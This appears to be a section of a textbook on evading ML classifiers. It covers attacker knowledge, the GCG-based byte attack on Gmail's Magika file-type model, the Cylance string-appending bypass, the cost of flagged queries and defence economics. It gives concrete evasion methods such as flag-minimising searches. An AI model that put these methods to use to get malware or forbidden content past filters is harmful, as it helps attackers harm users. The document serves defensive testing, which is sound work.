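The objection that the full-knowledge assumption is unrealistic combines two separate claims, that attackers don't compute gradients and that they don't know the defence. An attacker who knows which words make a spam filter more likely to accept a message can add them by hand, without computing gradients. Testers use gradients to find the filter's errors quickly, but attackers may find the same errors by guessing.

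Attackers can learn about a defence in several ways. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 7.7% of practitioners said their model was publicly available, and 48.1% said they took a third party's model and fine-tuned it on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to build a substitute for the fine-tuned one. An organisation may also put its model in a phone app or an antivirus program, where an attacker can study a copy without the organisation noticing.

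A deployed filter also faces many attackers over time. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of obtaining the weights in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

That group can then sell the weights or a finished attack to people who couldn't have produced either. Secrecy can still help for a while, but its value depends on how well an attacker can do without the secret. Against MELON, for example, the search succeeded in most cases without any knowledge of the defence.

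### A public model inside Gmail

Attackers had white-box access to part of Gmail's malware defence because Google had published the weights that Gmail was using for Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail first checks attachments for the signatures of known malware. It then uses Magika to identify each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Its developers had never presented it as robust to attack.

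Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, adapted the GCG algorithm to choose which bytes of a file to change. They wanted to make Magika misidentify a malicious file, so that Gmail would send it to the wrong scanner. They first ignored whether the files still worked, and fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 test files by changing five bytes. They then took seven common file types and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. This time they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more changes they reached 100%.

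With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through the live service. They chose one that popular antivirus programs didn't detect and altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type checks. They also removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail would have sent a file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled. The missing ending might stop some recipients from opening the file, although it still opened correctly on one version of Linux. The 90% success rate applies to Magika alone. The live test shows that an attack on the whole pipeline is possible, but it doesn't measure how often one would work.

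Google could have retrained Magika and kept the new weights private. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence by building attacks on one copy of the model and trying them on another trained from a different random start. With ten bytes changed, 35% of the attacks transferred, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target model's weights. Attackers who trained more substitutes came close to the white-box result. An attacker with enough substitutes could still succeed more than 90% of the time when the defender hid which parts of the file the model reads. The attacker could also send test files to narrow down the hidden positions.

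The researchers got better results by scrambling the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the model. They used one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. One round added less than a microsecond per file, but more rounds made the classifier much less accurate. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail.

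The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but real attackers don't have to keep it small. Many file types have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file, and enough random changes can defeat even the new defence. An attacker who queries the real system also does better than one who relies on substitutes, and one who steals the key and weights can attack the model directly. Nasr and colleagues claim only that the public model no longer gives an attacker an advantage against the private one, which is useful for Google but much narrower than a claim that the private model is robust.

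### The Cylance bypass

An earlier case involved a product that wasn't open source. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber analysed the model in Cylance's antivirus program in 2019. They found that it relied heavily on strings, pieces of text inside a file, and was strongly biased towards a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had listed some of the game's files as safe, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers added strings from the game to the end of malicious files, much as spammers pad messages with words from legitimate mail.

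The AI Incident Database's entry on this bypass describes a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal attack. It quotes Skylight's claim that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. Even at that rate, an attacker would need only a few malicious programs to find one that worked. Finding the bias took expertise, but anyone could then add the strings without computing a gradient or rewriting the malware.

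Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight published its findings. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop attacks that used the published strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed other attacks. It advised customers to use additional layers of detection.

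### What failed queries cost

An attacker who has to query a live service pays for mistakes. A social network may suspend an account that keeps uploading forbidden pictures, while it ignores thousands of harmless uploads. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

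One study found that between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing label-only attacks on ImageNet received the label the attacker was trying to avoid. A service that bans users would quickly notice such an attack.

The attacker can reduce the number of flags by making more queries. Suppose there are 1,000 positions between a harmless picture and a forbidden one, and the attacker wants to find where the filter starts flagging. A binary search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. If the attacker starts at the harmless end and moves one position at a time, the search may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. A compromise is to move 32 positions at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last interval one position at a time. This takes at most 63 queries and two flags.

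Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to modify RayS, the label-only attack that searches with blocks of pixels, and tested the original and modified versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. The table gives the number of queries needed to reduce the median change to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column assumes that the attacker abandons an account after seven flags, when Facebook's published rules impose a one-day restriction.

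| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

If an ordinary query cost a tenth of a cent and a flag cost an extra dollar, the original attack would cost about $172 per image and the modified one about $79. These prices are invented, but their ratio is plausible, because Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query on a large social network costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Needing twelve accounts per image may be too much for a casual user but acceptable to a criminal business.

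Avoiding flags is harder when the attacker wants a small L2 change. The modified L2 attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many total queries as the originals. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that such attacks can generate millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is expensive even when each query is cheap. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) says that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

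Access to the filter's scores doesn't necessarily make an attack less conspicuous. Attacks that use scores usually start from the forbidden input and improve it gradually, so the filter flags almost every query until the attack succeeds. A transfer attack succeeds less often, but it causes no flags while the attacker works on a substitute, unless the attacker trains the substitute on the real filter's answers and has to trigger flags to collect enough flagged examples.

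A failed attempt can also take time and use up material. If a service delays its decision, the attacker has to wait before trying the next version. If the service catches a malicious file, the defender can add the file's signature to a list, and the attacker may have to prepare a new file. An attacker who can run a copy of the filter offline avoids these delays and losses.

### When a defence is worth its cost

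Even a realistic attack may be too rare to justify a defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model the choice as a game in which both sides have costs. If the attacker alters a share ρ of the inputs, then

correct classification rate = (1 − ρ) × ordinary accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

They applied this to Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The network without adversarial training classified more images correctly overall than the adversarially trained one when fewer than about 17% of the images were adversarial.

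That threshold applies only if all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls from 17% to about 2%, and if it is 100 times as harmful, to about 0.2%. A bank may therefore need a defence against an attack that affects one transaction in 500, while a photo-sorting app could reasonably do without one.

The attacker makes a similar calculation. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, the expected profit from one attempt is

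(success rate × gain from success) − (failure rate × cost of failure) − cost of making the attack

Suppose a success brings in $10, a failure costs $2 and each attempt costs $1 to prepare. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 25%, so a defence that cuts the rate from 90% to 20% makes the attack unprofitable. If better software makes preparation free, the break-even rate falls to about 17%, and the attack is profitable again at a 20% success rate. A defender who relies on this argument should therefore check the attacker's costs regularly.

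### Choosing the knowledge level for a test

The tester should start by listing what an attacker could obtain legally, including published weights, installed copies, older versions and any public model the filter is based on. The tester should then set limits on the attacker's total queries and flagged queries. For example, if a service suspends accounts after seven flags and an attacker could afford ten accounts, the limit is 70 flagged queries. The tester then chooses attacks according to how the organisation has deployed the filter.

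| Deployment | Main test | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, or one installed on users' devices | Full knowledge, with unlimited private queries | Query and transfer attacks, in case the gradients mislead |
| Hosted filter that returns scores | Score-based attacks within the service's query limit, and transfer from substitutes | Full knowledge, on a private copy |
| Hosted filter that returns only decisions | Label-only attacks within limits on total and flagged queries, and transfer from substitutes | Full knowledge, on a private copy |

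If a model's weights are public and the full-knowledge attack often succeeds, the tester can say that anyone with the model and enough skill can evade it. Query limits don't change this, because the attacker can prepare the input on their own copy. If few attacks succeed and checks find no fault in the attack method, the tester can report that a well-informed attacker rarely got through within the stated budget. An organisation that publishes one version and runs another, as Google now does with Magika, should also test whether attacks on the public version transfer to the private one.

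For a hosted filter that returns scores, a low success rate in the main test supports a claim such as "Without our weights, and with 1,000 queries per message, our strongest attack got 4% of messages through." The substitute models used in the test should have the same design as the filter and similar training data, since the design is more likely to leak than the weights. If the full-knowledge attack gets 90% of messages through the same filter, the tester should report both figures, because most of the protection then depends on keeping the weights secret. The company also needs a plan for replacing the model after a leak.

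For a hosted filter that returns only decisions, the tester can report how many flagged queries an attack needs as well as how often it works. If the most efficient successful attack needed 79 flagged queries per image, the tester should claim that evasion takes at most 79, because a better attack might need fewer. The result applies only while the service enforces its limits on flagged queries. If users can open new accounts for free, the number of flagged queries is a poor measure of the attacker's real expense.

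In all three cases, the tester should say whether the attack faced one classifier or the whole system. Another layer may stop an attack that fools the classifier, and an attacker may find a way round a classifier they can't fool. The tester should also repeat the work when attackers' access changes. Adding scores to a service's replies gives attackers more information from every query, and putting the filter in a phone app lets them query it for free. The company should run the full-knowledge test before it releases the app, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
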